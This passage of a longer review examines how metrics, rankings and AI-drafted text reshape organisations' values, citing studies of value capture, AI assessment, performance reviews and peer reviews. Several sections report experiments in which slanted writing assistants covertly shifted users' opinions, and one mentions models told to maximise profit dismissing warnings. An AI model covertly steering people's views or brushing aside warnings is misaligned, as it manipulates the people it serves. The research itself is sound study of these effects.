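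None of these works follows an organisation that tried to remove a priority from its AI system and failed. The case for freezing therefore rests on separate evidence that software takes discretion away from some staff and that work adapts to the software, along with models of how feedback could then entrench a priority. This makes lock-in a reasonable worry for large systems that many other arrangements depend on, especially where a company retrains the system on its own results. Lock-in is much less plausible for an assistant that runs on a page of instructions.

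Before calling a priority locked in, Sydow and colleagues would want to see a better alternative that the organisation cannot pursue and a self-reinforcing mechanism that explains why. The end of a software contract would be a good time to check. Suppose the call centre buys a new system, can choose any target, and hears its staff argue for longer calls. If it still sets the limit at seven minutes because the rota and the bonuses depend on it, the priority is locked in, and the old software was only one of the causes.

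## How scores and rankings change what an organisation values

The call centre might also keep its seven-minute limit because, after ten years of weekly scores, its managers may sincerely believe that a short call is a good call. They could change the target easily, but they no longer want to. Sociologists and philosophers have described how this could happen in three steps: a score puts different things on one scale, people adjust their behaviour to it, and the score then replaces the value it stood for. Researchers have documented the first two steps well, but the third is harder to establish, and the best examples of it do not involve AI.

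### Putting unlike things on one scale

The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens call the first step commensuration, which means turning different qualities into amounts of the same thing. Suppose one call-centre worker calms an angry customer, another spots a fraud and a third explains a bill in two minutes. A supervisor who has listened to all three calls may see no point in asking which was best. Once each call has a score out of 100, that question has an answer, and the supervisor can also average the scores, compare teams and plot a trend.

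Much of what she heard on the calls is missing from the score. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, explains why large organisations accept this loss, using an example from the historian Theodore Porter. People in England once measured land in hides. Each hide was enough land to support an average family, so a hide of fertile land was smaller than a hide of poor land. The measure tracked what people cared about, but applying it took local knowledge. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can record acres, add them up and check somebody else's figures. Nguyen argues that metrics for large institutions have to leave out local circumstances so that people in different places can use them consistently.

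A ranking leaves out even more than a score does. Suppose five branches score 92.0, 81.5, 81.3, 81.2 and 81.0 for service. The ranking makes them look evenly spaced, although the first branch leads the second by more than ten points and the second leads the last by half a point. If the last branch gains 0.4 points next month and the others stay the same, it rises to third place, and its manager may get credit for what was probably luck.

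The second step is reactivity, in which people change what they do because somebody is measuring them. Espeland and Michael Sauder studied it in American law schools, which the magazine *US News & World Report* ranks. According to Nguyen's account of their work, some schools used to concentrate on academic research, some on corporate law and some on serving their local communities. The ranking depended mostly on new students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates found jobs. A school that kept to a mission that the ranking didn't measure fell in the ranking and quickly lost donations and applicants. Most schools gave up their original missions and reorganised admissions and teaching around the ranking.

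### When the score becomes the value

Nguyen accepts that law school administrators may have been responding to perverse incentives, protecting their schools while their own values stayed the same. But he thinks the students' values did change. Applicants used to visit schools, read about their missions and work out what they wanted from a legal career. Once the rankings appeared, most applicants seemed to assume that the aim was to get into the "best" school, and that the rankings determined which school that was. Some had a practical reason, since employers also look at rankings, but Espeland and Sauder report that a majority seemed to care about the ranking itself.

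Nguyen calls this value capture, and defines it by three conditions. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still developing. Their surroundings present them with an explicit version of a value, typically simpler and often numerical. This version then comes to dominate their reasoning in that area, without their adapting it to their own situation. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen says that simplified values come from technologies as well as institutions. One of his examples is two friends on a European holiday who refused to go to the opera because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits. He guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art.

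The word "dominate" excludes many ordinary uses of numbers. For example, someone keeps control of her values when she counts her steps to get healthier, checks after a few months whether she feels better, and stops counting if she doesn't. The differences are easier to see if we imagine four call-centre workers who all have excellent scores for short calls.

| Response | Why her recorded calls are short | What she would do if the company stopped timing calls |
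|---|---|---|
| Gaming | She hangs up on difficult customers and rings them back, so that one long call counts as two | Stop hanging up |
| Following an incentive | She wants the bonus, though she thinks some customers need longer | Give those customers longer |
| Controlled use of a proxy | She has checked that brisk calls usually help her customers | Keep most calls brisk, and keep checking |
| Value capture | She thinks that a good call is a short one | Keep calls short, and judge her colleagues by the same standard |

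The last column is only a rough test, because a habit can outlast the reason for it. A better test would be to play each worker a recording of a 15-minute call in which a colleague patiently solves a hard problem, and ask whether the colleague handled it well.

Nguyen also distinguishes two kinds of capture. In wholesale capture, people change how they describe their values. In application capture, they describe their values in the same words but use the metric to judge whether they have lived up to them. For example, an academic may still say that she cares about truth but judge her articles by their citation counts. Application capture is the more worrying kind for an organisation because the stated values stay the same, so a staff survey about values would probably miss the change. A company can keep "customers come first" on its website while its managers use only call times to judge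 whether that is true.

Whole organisations can be vulnerable to capture too. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life. Its first publishers included a long report warning that the ranking was a gross simplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, readers largely ignored the report, and governments became very keen to climb the ranking although doing so brought no concrete rewards. This is better evidence of capture than the law schools' behaviour, because lost donations can't explain it. But governments also like prestige, and a minister might pursue a higher rank for the headlines without changing her mind about what makes a life go well.

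Nguyen suggests that numbers are appealing partly because they are easy to process. Psychologists have found that people are more inclined to believe a claim when it is easy to take in, even if only because the font is more legible. Standard metrics also make decisions easy to justify. A manager who tells the board that satisfaction rose by four points has much less explaining to do than one who says that customers seem calmer.

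Nguyen accepts that people get most of their values from outside, from parents, colleagues and professions. He doesn't think value capture is always wrong, since people often choose a ready-made goal because it motivates them. He objects that they lose the chance to adjust it. When he took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual goal of climbing ever harder routes, and was miserable. He then looked for elegant routes that he could climb with control, and enjoyed himself. Groups can adjust their goals in a similar way, but a law school can't change the formula a magazine uses to rank it.

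This complaint applies most clearly to scores that a company buys from a vendor or receives from an outside body, and to branches that have to use the scores head office chooses. It applies less when a company can edit its own formula. A company that wrote its own measure of good service, and revises it every year after listening to staff and customers, is doing what Nguyen recommends.

### Two ways to rate a hotel

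Hotels depend heavily on ratings they do not control. In *What happens when evaluation goes online?*, Orlikowski and Scott (2014) compared two prominent rating schemes and found significant differences in how they worked and how they affected hotels. The AA, a British motoring organisation, sends inspectors to hotels to award stars according to published standards. On the website TripAdvisor, guests write reviews, which an algorithm uses to rank the hotels in each area.

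A hotel owner who wants another star can look up what her hotel lacks, fix it and wait for the inspector, whatever the hotel next door does. On TripAdvisor, she can fall in the ranking because a neighbour has improved, and any guest could post a damaging review at any time. Guests bring their own standards, so one may praise the breakfast while another complains about the seagulls. What counts as a good hotel depends less on a profession's agreed list and more on what recent guests chose to mention. When hotels adapt to the reviews, they help make the reviews accurate, which is a form of performativity.

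It isn't clear that this change is for the worse. Hotels exist for their guests, and an inspector's list can preserve requirements that guests stopped caring about years ago. The comparison also can't isolate the algorithm's effect, because online reviews gave guests a public voice at the same time as software began turning their opinions into a ranking. A paper guidebook that printed thousands of guests' letters might have had some of the same effects.

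### Applicants who think AI is judging them

Experiments can separate the effect of who or what is judging from the effect of being judged at all. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants and found that when AI assesses them, people emphasise their analytical side and play down their intuition and emotions. They call this the AI assessment effect.

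In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and learned that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. On seven-point scales, those facing the AI gave higher ratings to an analytical approach (6.00 against 5.59) and lower ratings to an intuitive one (4.20 against 4.82). In another study, 1,789 people had a real reason to do well because they wanted to join an exclusive research pool. They ranked eight attributes by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes could add up to anything from 10 (all four ranked first) to 26 (all four ranked last). The median total was 16 for people who expected an algorithm to assess them and 18 for those who expected a person. The effect is therefore small, but it appears even when people's answers have consequences.

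People seem to present themselves as more analytical to AI because they believe it gives more weight to analysis than people do. When the researchers asked participants to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, the participants presented themselves much as they would to a person. When the researchers told participants it was a mistake to think that an algorithm can't process emotions and intuition, the effect reversed. When AI handled the early stages and a human made the final decision, the effect was weaker but did not disappear.

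People can change their behaviour because they think AI is assessing them, even when it isn't. Goergen and colleagues also surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had taken game-based tests from Equalture, a recruitment software company. Rotterdam School of Management (2025) reports that Equalture's software doesn't use AI. The company had not told applicants who or what assessed the results, but most suspected an algorithm. The more strongly they suspected it, the more they said they had adjusted their behaviour, though the correlation was only 0.12.

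In one study, 27% of participants would have been selected only under AI assessment. The selection was hypothetical. Participants rated how analytically they approached tasks, and the researchers assumed that an employer would accept anyone who scored above 6 out of 7. Other cut-offs produced similar patterns. But people's answers to such questions vary from day to day, so the 27% probably includes some people whose scores would have crossed the cut-off even if the assessor had stayed the same. The figure shows that the effect could matter for hiring, but not how many people would gain or lose a job because of it.

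The same study asked some participants to describe themselves without telling them about any assessment. Their average analytical score was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected AI. So people adjust their self-descriptions for human assessors too, but less than for AI. In exploratory analyses, participants facing AI also gave lower ratings to their creativity, risk-taking, effort, and ethical and social considerations. The lower ratings for ethical and social considerations may matter most for an organisation's values. An employer that wants people who think about the ethics of their work might hear less about it from applicants because it has announced that AI will read their answers.

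None of the 12 studies measured what an employer values. The University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025) warns that companies could lose diversity in thinking styles, and quotes de Bellis as saying that "our humanity is lost". The experiments don't support claims that strong. For an employer's values to change, applicants who stress their analytical side would have to get more of the jobs and actually be more analytical than the people they displaced. Their colleagues would then have to give analysis more weight when judging each other's work. If applicants only present themselves as more analytical, the employer will hire much the same sort of people as before.

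Rotterdam School of Management advises employers to tell applicants which criteria their AI uses. This might correct a mistaken belief about which qualities AI scores highly, as the experiments did, but applicants would also know which qualities to exaggerate.

### Sales staff who only pretended to comply

*Make way for the algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends, Faraj and colleagues, 2021) describes sales staff who put on a show in the hope of being left alone, whereas job applicants do so to please an assessor. The two-year study took place in the sales department of a large telecoms company, where 100 account managers sold to other businesses. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020), the managers got to know their customers through frequent lunches and sporting events, and kept track of their family lives. The company then brought in data scientists, who were unfamiliar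 with selling, to build models that would identify sales opportunities from large sets of past data.

The account managers disliked the new approach but didn't fight it openly. They claimed to use the models and carried on much as before. The data scientists knew how little the account managers used the models, but hid this from senior management and announced that the project was a great success. Because each group's pretence supported the other's, management concluded that the models worked and introduced them fully. The account managers eventually lost their jobs.

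Pachidi and colleagues call the result a change in the company's "regime of knowing", meaning what people there think is worth knowing, how they find it out, and who has the authority to decide. The company had relied on close relationships to understand its customers, and came to rely on a model's predictions about them.

The company's values changed because management adopted a different standard and then removed the people who held the old one. The account managers did not undergo value capture themselves, as they seem to have kept believing that you understand a customer by meeting her. A survey of their individual opinions over time could have found no change. The case also makes the workarounds in call centres look riskier. A worker who secretly rings a customer back helps to hide the faults of an existing target, but the account managers helped to justify extending a system they opposed.

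The study warns managers against making radical changes without real evidence that the new way of knowing customers is better. That warning is fair, but it doesn't show that the old way was better. Some of the lunches may have been pleasant but useless. We also can't tell from one company's history whether the account managers would have kept their jobs if they had objected openly, but doing so would at least have given management a more accurate picture of what the models were contributing.

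### Efficiency, and counting the use of AI

People in a company may all value efficiency without being clear about what it includes. *The Values of Value in AI Adoption* (Cha, Wieczorek and Wong, 2026) reports on workshops with 15 user-experience (UX) designers, who work on how people use products such as apps and websites, and on later individual interviews with 14 of them. The designers consistently named efficiency and productivity as their main reasons for using AI, and one felt that it made them "10 times better". But they found it hard to say what efficiency was. Some had spent hours on failed prompts, time that nobody counted, or had found invented links in a colleague's strategy document. If a tool saves its user an hour but a colleague then spends two hours checking the output, the tool looks efficient only when the colleague's time is left out.

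As the designers discussed these problems, they broadened efficiency to include whether colleagues could trust the output, who was responsible for it and whether junior staff were still learning the craft. They said leaders more often meant cost savings and productivity figures. This broadening is almost the opposite of value capture, because the designers gave a thin word a richer meaning. But Cha and colleagues met each group only once and based part of the workshop on invented scenarios. Their study is good evidence that people at work disagree about what efficiency means, but it can't show that AI changed what any of them meant by it.

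The designers also said that organisations often counted sign-ups and downloads to judge whether their investment in AI was paying off. These numbers are easy to collect, but a download counts even if the designer then decides that the tool is useless.

Some firms have gone further and now judge staff partly on their use of AI. In April 2025, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told employees in a memo that the company would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews. This is reasonable in that people often need a push to learn a new tool, but rating AI use can make it a goal in itself rather than a means of doing good work. One manager in Cha and colleagues' workshops said that she had to push team members who avoided AI for ethical reasons. A simple count of AI use would give these people the same low mark as colleagues who had never bothered to try it, so their ethical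 objection would be treated as poor performance.

Productivity assistants could have a similar effect on teamwork. Suppose an assistant manages people's calendars to protect uninterrupted time and reports each person's "focus hours" every Friday. One engineer has 25 focus hours and finishes five tasks. Another has 15, because she spent ten hours helping three new colleagues, who between them finished eight tasks sooner as a result. The weekly report puts the first engineer well ahead. If Nguyen is right, the team may start to think of good work as uninterrupted solo work, because the assistant gives them a clear number for concentration and none for helpfulness. To confirm this, a researcher would need to find people treating a colleague's question as an interruption even in weeks when they had switched the assistant off. If people avoided questions only when the assistant was counting their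 hours, they would be following an incentive.

### Haven't managers always done this?

Most of this happened before AI. A magazine ranked the law schools with a fairly simple formula, and schools reduced their pupils to grades long before computers. Value capture needs little more than a simple number and an organisation that pays attention to it, so AI may be just the latest source of numbers. But AI could still affect how much work gets a score, what sort of thing the score covers and how readily people accept it.

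AI can score far more work than people can for the same money. In *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), 208 online workers wrote captions for 20 images each, and ChatGPT and three graduate students each graded all 4,160 captions. ChatGPT cost $11.67, or about 0.3 cents per caption, plus a day of programming. The students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total, or about 52 cents per grade. At such prices, a call centre that once checked a few calls a month can score all of them. Staff could follow their own idea of good service in the calls nobody checked, so scoring every call may matter more than the small cost suggests. But the prices show only that employers can afford to score everything, not that staff then change their values.

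Almog and colleagues came close to directly testing whether people work differently when an AI judges them instead of a human. They told each worker that either ChatGPT or a graduate student would judge their image captions, using the same three criteria, and paid a dollar for every caption in the top 30% for its image. Workers who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions (251 characters against 229) in less time. They also pasted in text about twice as often (in 20.1% of captions against 10.4%), which suggests they got more help from other tools.

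The effect on quality is less clear than the paper's summary implies. The graduate students gave slightly higher grades to captions written for ChatGPT, while ChatGPT gave them lower grades. Both gave them lower grades once the researchers controlled for length. But the choice of judge affected caption length, and both kinds of grader tended to prefer longer captions, so controlling for length removes part of the effect the experiment was meant to measure. It is safer to conclude that people worked differently for an AI judge than that they worked worse. The experiment took place in November 2024, and people's expectations of AI judges may have changed a lot since.

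Older metrics favoured things that a clerk could count, such as minutes and sales, whereas a language model can grade a caption for being "interesting". Organisations might even be able to build a measure that, like the hide, accounts for local circumstances but that head office can still apply everywhere. For example, a call's score could allow for a confused customer or a complicated bill. That would weaken Nguyen's argument that metrics for large institutions have to be narrow. However, the graders in this experiment still had to express "interesting" as a number from 0 to 3. Managers who see only the number will lose the detail when the score is reported, rather than when the work is assessed.

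AI may also seem more neutral than a manager. Nguyen reports that people give numbers too much credit whatever their source, so a score from a spreadsheet already has some of this advantage. Goergen and colleagues found that people expect AI to reward analysis, which is a belief about its preferences, not its fairness. To show that scores change what staff value more when staff think AI produced them, researchers would have to give staff the same scores for a year, tell half that the scores came from AI and half that they came from a manager, and then compare how the two groups judged unscored work. Goergen's and Almog's studies also vary the judge, but they measure how people present themselves or do a task, not what they have come to value.

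One designer in Cha and colleagues' workshops said that her coworkers tended to accept an AI system's output as the answer because it was "less political" than taking somebody's side, and that they had become less willing to debate or come up with ideas of their own. She had valued some of those conflicts because they led to designs that everyone could accept. Skipping such an argument saves time, so a company that measures efficiency by speed will count it as an improvement.

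## How AI-written text changes what counts as a good reason

A team that accepts an AI system's answer to avoid an argument usually accepts its reasons too. In *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles*, Bate and Lloyd (2026) worry more about the reasons than the answers. They point out that generative AI writes the summaries, policy drafts, emails and performance feedback in which organisations explain themselves, and can instantly supply a confident, professional-sounding reason. This may change what people accept as a good reason even if nobody decides to change the organisation's values.

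### How a draft could become a standard

Bate and Lloyd, who teach at the University of Auckland Business School, use the term value drift for "a gradual shift in what feels normal, reasonable or acceptable". It happens as people adapt their work to what the technology makes easy and convincing. For example, a sole trader who answers customers with AI may come to think that being responsive means replying instantly rather than with care. They compare this to social media's effect on privacy. People still value privacy, but things that once felt intrusive now seem normal to many younger users.

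In *Holding the Line*, Haskell uses "values drift" slightly differently, to mean an organisation's slow movement away from its stated commitments through many small, plausible decisions. In one of her examples, a wellbeing tool becomes a way of monitoring performance. An auditor could detect this by comparing what the company does with what it promised. That comparison may not reveal the drift Bate and Lloyd describe, because the auditor and the staff may both have changed how they understand the promise.

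Bate and Lloyd's article is an opinion piece with no data of its own, and their argument needs several steps:

| Step | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff learn what counts as a good reason partly from the texts in which their organisation explains itself | Empirical | Staff skip these texts and learn from who gets promoted |
| Generative AI drafts many of these texts | Empirical | People use it only for trivial messages |
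| The drafts favour different reasons from those that staff would have given | Empirical | Only the wording differs |
| Staff keep these reasons, and come to use them even without AI | Empirical | Staff judge unaided cases as they did before |
| Nobody decides on the change | Empirical | Managers planned it |
| A lasting change in the reasons people accept is a change in values | Conceptual | The reasons are decoration, and people's choices stay the same |

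The claim about AI's role in drafting is the easiest to support. About half of the people who use AI at work use it for writing, and Microsoft has built its Copilot assistant into Word, Outlook and Teams. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) reports an experiment with over 6,000 workers during Copilot's early rollout. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025), one product manager says that AI takes the team "from 0-80% on documents" when given a few ideas and some links. Someone who starts with a document that is 80% finished will probably spend more time correcting the reasons it gives than thinking of new ones.

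### Three years of performance reviews

In Bate and Lloyd's main example, a manager uses AI to draft performance feedback because she wants to avoid a hard conversation. They say that the tone becomes smoother, but it becomes harder to identify the judgement and who is accountable for it. The example ends there, although the argument depends on what happens over several rounds of reviews.

Suppose a manager supervises a technician who does excellent repairs but often goes home without telling the next shift what is unfinished. In the first year, she writes in his review that his colleagues stayed late six times because of him and that this has to stop. She then asks an AI assistant to make the review more constructive, and the version he receives describes "an opportunity to strengthen handover communication". The manager still knows what she thinks and could tell him if he asked. But she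 has stopped looking for words that are both honest and kind, and she may also skip the meeting where she would have had to defend them.

In the second year the manager starts with the assistant instead of her own notes. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) describes a similar request, in which a manager asks for a team member's main achievements based on emails, chats and shared documents. It warns that the answer may cover only some aspects of the person's performance. Colleagues complained about the technician's handovers in the corridor, not in writing, so the summary doesn't mention them. The manager adds a sentence about the handovers, and the assistant softens it. By now most managers in the company work like this, and when one writes a blunt review, the personnel department asks him to tone it down.

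In the third year a new manager reads the old reviews to find out how the company writes them, and learns that good feedback is balanced and encouraging. The technician then misses a promotion and asks why, but nothing in his file explains it. The previous manager signed the reviews, so she is formally responsible, but she can't remember which phrases were hers or why the handovers got only half a sentence. The survey of product managers has the principle "Accountability must not be delegated to non-human actors" in its title. Her signature satisfies that principle on paper, although she can no longer give the reasons. Fair feedback at this company used to mean telling people about a problem in time to fix it, but has come to mean using the same pleasant tone with everyone.

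Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan and Others Let AI Into Performance Reviews, Cautiously* (2025) reports that JPMorgan Chase lets managers use AI to help write reviews, and that many managers elsewhere do so whether or not their employers approve. There is also some evidence that language models are lenient raters. IZA@LISER's *AI as the evaluator* (2026), from a network of labour economists, summarises experiments in which Rainer Michael Rilke and Dirk Sliwka asked a language model to rate the chief executives of large American companies and put 20% of them in each category. The model almost never used the lowest category.

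However, human managers are lenient too, and the model probably learned the habit from what people write. BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* describes an experiment in which managers who could choose whether to follow an algorithm's recommended ratings fell back on protecting their working relationships. When Rilke and Sliwka's model had objective but imprecise signals of each worker's performance, it was not lenient and was more accurate than human raters. If the company had kept a log of missed handovers, an AI system might have given the technician a franker review than his manager wanted to write.

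### Whether the drafts change more than the wording

AI could make an organisation's documents sound alike without affecting its reasons. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) studies 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction. It cites work by Sourati and colleagues on 880,000 texts, which found that language models made writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content the same. It also cites experiments in which people who wrote with a model produced less varied arguments or more similar stories. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) finds that traces of authors' native languages have become weaker in research abstracts since language models arrived, a change that need not affect a company's reasons if it happens in the company's documents too.

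In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) argue that using AI also changes the meaning of what people write. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, randomly assigning 45 to write without AI and 55 to a group that could use GPT-4o mini as they liked. Twenty-seven of the 55 used it to generate much of their text. The share of essays that took a neutral position was 68.9% higher among these heavy users than among people who wrote without AI. Heavy users also relied more on statistics and expert opinion and less on personal experience. They felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them.

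This fits Bate and Lloyd's prediction of smoother prose with less visible judgement, but heavy use was not randomly assigned. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been most likely to let the model write for them. People who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like the control group's.

The researchers' second experiment avoids this problem. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021 and then revised using expert feedback. They asked three models to revise the same first drafts using the same feedback. The models made larger changes than the students, and mostly in the same direction, while the students' changes varied. Students typically scored between 0.2 and 0.3 on a measure of how much the vocabulary changed, but even Claude Haiku, the model with the lowest score, averaged 0.476. The models also cut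 pronouns by 40% to 60%, so "I" and "we" often disappeared.

Abdulhai and colleagues measured changes in meaning by converting each essay into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Such lists can reflect style as well as meaning, so the averages aren't enough to tell whether the arguments changed. The examples are clearer. In one, a student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, which the researchers had asked to correct only the grammar, changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and deleted "perhaps". The conclusion stayed roughly the same, but the edited reason supported the opposite conclusion. A busy manager might miss such a change in a document whose conclusion she already agreed with.

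### Reviewers with different criteria

The best evidence from a working institution comes from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference where researchers review each other's papers. The conference did not allow reviewers to generate reviews with AI, but detection software classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews for its 2026 meeting as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues chose 9,000 papers that had one review classified as AI-generated and one that was not, and used a language model to list the strengths and weaknesses mentioned in each review.

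The AI reviews were 136% more likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the results, and 84% more likely to comment on whether the method would work at a larger scale. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to discuss its relevance. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, compared with 4.13 for the human ones. (The paper's summary says that the difference is a full point, which its own figures contradict.)

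Both reviews concerned the same paper, so differences between papers can't explain these results. Differences between reviewers might explain part of them, since people who break a conference's rules may also be less careful readers. The detection software can also make mistakes. Still, the study shows that AI can change which reasons an institution gives for its decisions while its official criteria stay the same.

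The study doesn't show that any human reviewer has come to care less about clarity. That might happen indirectly if authors learned from their reviews to add larger-scale tests and spend less time on clear explanations, then reviewed other people's papers by the same standard. This wouldn't necessarily be bad for science, since reproducibility matters and human reviewers may have neglected it.

### Whether writers come to agree with the draft

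*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on whether a writing assistant can change its user's opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others received suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. People whose assistant favoured social media were twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction.

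In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant shifted opinion by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. This is a small effect, but the participants had spent only a few minutes on the task and written most of their sentences themselves. Few noticed the slant. Even when the assistant disagreed with them, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

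A team that again included Mor Naaman of Cornell University published a larger follow-up study in March 2026. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the study involved over 2,500 people and covered topics such as the death penalty and standardised testing. People who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who didn't. This happened even to people who accepted none of the suggestions, and a warning that the AI could make mistakes did not prevent it. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, writing with the assistant changed people's attitudes more than reading the same arguments as a list.

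*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this can happen to people who think for themselves. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from ideas that a biased assistant suggested. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, but the same thing could happen in an office. Suppose a policy team has to justify closing a rural branch, and an assistant offers three reasons about cost and one about staffing. The team may sincerely agree with all four and never discuss the elderly customers who can't drive.

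All three studies used assistants that favoured one side, so they show what a slanted assistant can do, not whether ordinary office assistants are slanted. But an employer can introduce a slant by accident. In So's experiment with financial assistants, an ordinary instruction to maximise profit made several models more likely to dismiss ambiguous warnings. An assistant with the same instruction might offer its users more financial reasons.

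### When people judge without the AI's answer

Workers might agree with a draft while it is on the screen but return to their own standards the next day. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) comes closer to testing this, in experiments with 1,401 people. In the first experiment, participants saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad. An initial group of 50 people chose "more sad" for 53% of the sets, and an AI system trained on their answers chose it for 65%.

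New participants then judged 300 sets, each time giving their own answer, seeing the AI's and having the chance to change theirs. Glickman and Sharot focused on the first answers, which participants gave before seeing the AI's answer for that set. Participants had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the AI. With the AI, the average rose to 56.3%, and it reached 61.4% in the last block of trials. A comparison group who saw other people's answers showed no such change. When participants believed that the AI was a person, the figure in the last block was only 55.3%, so part of the effect came from the AI label.

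People can therefore pick up an AI system's tendency and apply it to new cases by themselves, and they may not notice. In an experiment on judging the direction of moving dots, a biased algorithm made people more biased and an accurate one made them more accurate, by similar amounts, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. In another experiment, people looked at AI-generated pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men. Afterwards, they were more likely to choose a White man as the person most likely to be a financial manager.

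A manager who has read hundreds of mild AI drafts might judge the next employee more mildly even before she opens the assistant. But Glickman and Sharot's participants were judging faces and dots, where there is a right answer, and had no colleagues to disagree with them. A manager also has much stronger opinions about her staff than the participants had about faces they saw for half a second.

### What workplace studies have measured

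Long-term changes in an organisation's values are harder to study than changes in a single session. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. AI made the service faster and raised customers' ratings, but it did not improve the study's objective measure of quality, based on how often customers had to try again. The average gains also hid a decline in quality among some of the best workers. If Alibaba judged its service only by speed and ratings, it might conclude that AI had made the service better in every way. Bate and Lloyd expect this change in the sole trader's idea of responsiveness, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone's idea of good service had changed.

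INSEAD, a business school, describes a randomised experiment with 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. After three months, employees with an AI assistant had become more central in their colleagues' networks for collaborating and sharing knowledge. That is mildly reassuring, since people who talk to each other more have more chances to question a reason that came from an AI-written draft. But the assistant had access to the firm's own knowledge, which may have made its users better people to ask.

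For *Enacting Large Language Models at Work*, Klenk (2026) observed and interviewed seven employees of a small German electronics manufacturer between June and August 2025. They usually framed a task, had AI produce a draft, and then checked and refined it. Their habits became more settled over the summer as reusable prompts replaced trial and error. Klenk warns that when employees work alone with AI, they can bypass the conversations in which junior staff learn from senior ones, and that plausible drafts can make employees look expert in subjects they don't understand.

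None of these studies followed one organisation's values from before it adopted AI until after. Klenk's comes closest, but he studied work routines, for less than three months, in a company that already used AI. Experiments provide evidence that drafts can favour certain reasons and that writers can absorb them, but it is still a prediction that whole organisations then change their standards. Testing it would require a record of how staff justified their decisions before their organisation adopted AI.

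### Readers who ignore the text, and drafts that expose a trade-off

The co-writing experiments studied writers, but most people in an organisation only read its explanations, and they may not take them seriously if AI helped write them. University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* describes a survey of 1,100 professionals, which found that AI can make managers' emails more professional but that regular use can undermine employees' trust. The University Network's *Is Using AI for Workplace Communication Damaging Your Credibility?* adds that 83% of employees considered a message sincere when managers had used little AI, compared with 40% to 52% when managers had used a lot.

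Employees who think a review is insincere are unlikely to adopt its standards. The technician might ignore his pleasant paragraph and work out what the company values from who gets promoted. The text would then not change his idea of good work, but the company would have lost a way to tell him about the handovers. Scepticism also protects readers only when they suspect AI wrote the text, and it does little for a new manager who copies the old reviews because he has no other examples.

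AI drafts might even make trade-offs more visible. Bate and Lloyd themselves suggest in an earlier article, *Managing through the AI mirror*, that automatically drafted reviews can prompt managers to think harder about tone and fairness, and that a policy team can use AI to simulate the views of people who are not in the room. A team that asked AI for the strongest objections to closing the rural branch would probably hear about the customers who can't drive. Dellarocas (2026), in *Gen AI Could Fix Performance Reviews—or Make Them Even Worse*, thinks that managers who now use AI to polish reviews could use it to bring out what makes each employee exceptional.

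There is some evidence that AI's effect on writing depends on how people use it. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) finds that AI help improved students' essays but made their structure more alike in some respects, and that the same model made the essays more varied when given a different prompt. So writing with AI does not inevitably cause value drift. Drift seems most likely where people use AI to avoid an awkward task, because someone who wants to avoid a hard conversation has little reason to ask for the strongest objections.

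Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. The technician's manager did the same in the first year, and could have compared her note with the assistant's version before sending it. She would have seen that the six late evenings were missing and had to decide whether to put them back.

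## When staff dispute an AI system's priorities

The technician's manager could put the six late evenings back without asking anyone, because nobody else had seen her first note. A score is easier to argue about, because several people can compare it with what they know of the person it describes. At one large company, recruiters, managers, job candidates and data analysts did this so persistently that they came to disagree about what fairness meant.

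### A recruitment tool at MultiCo

In *Hiring Algorithms*, Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019) studied a consumer goods company with almost 200,000 employees, which they call MultiCo. More than 10,000 people a year applied for 100 places on its European graduate programmes, and in September 2018 it launched an AI system from an outside vendor to help choose among the applicants. From October 2018 to April 2019, the researchers spent 726 hours watching people work with the system, including 110 meetings and 27 selection events. They also held 32 formal and 18 informal interviews.

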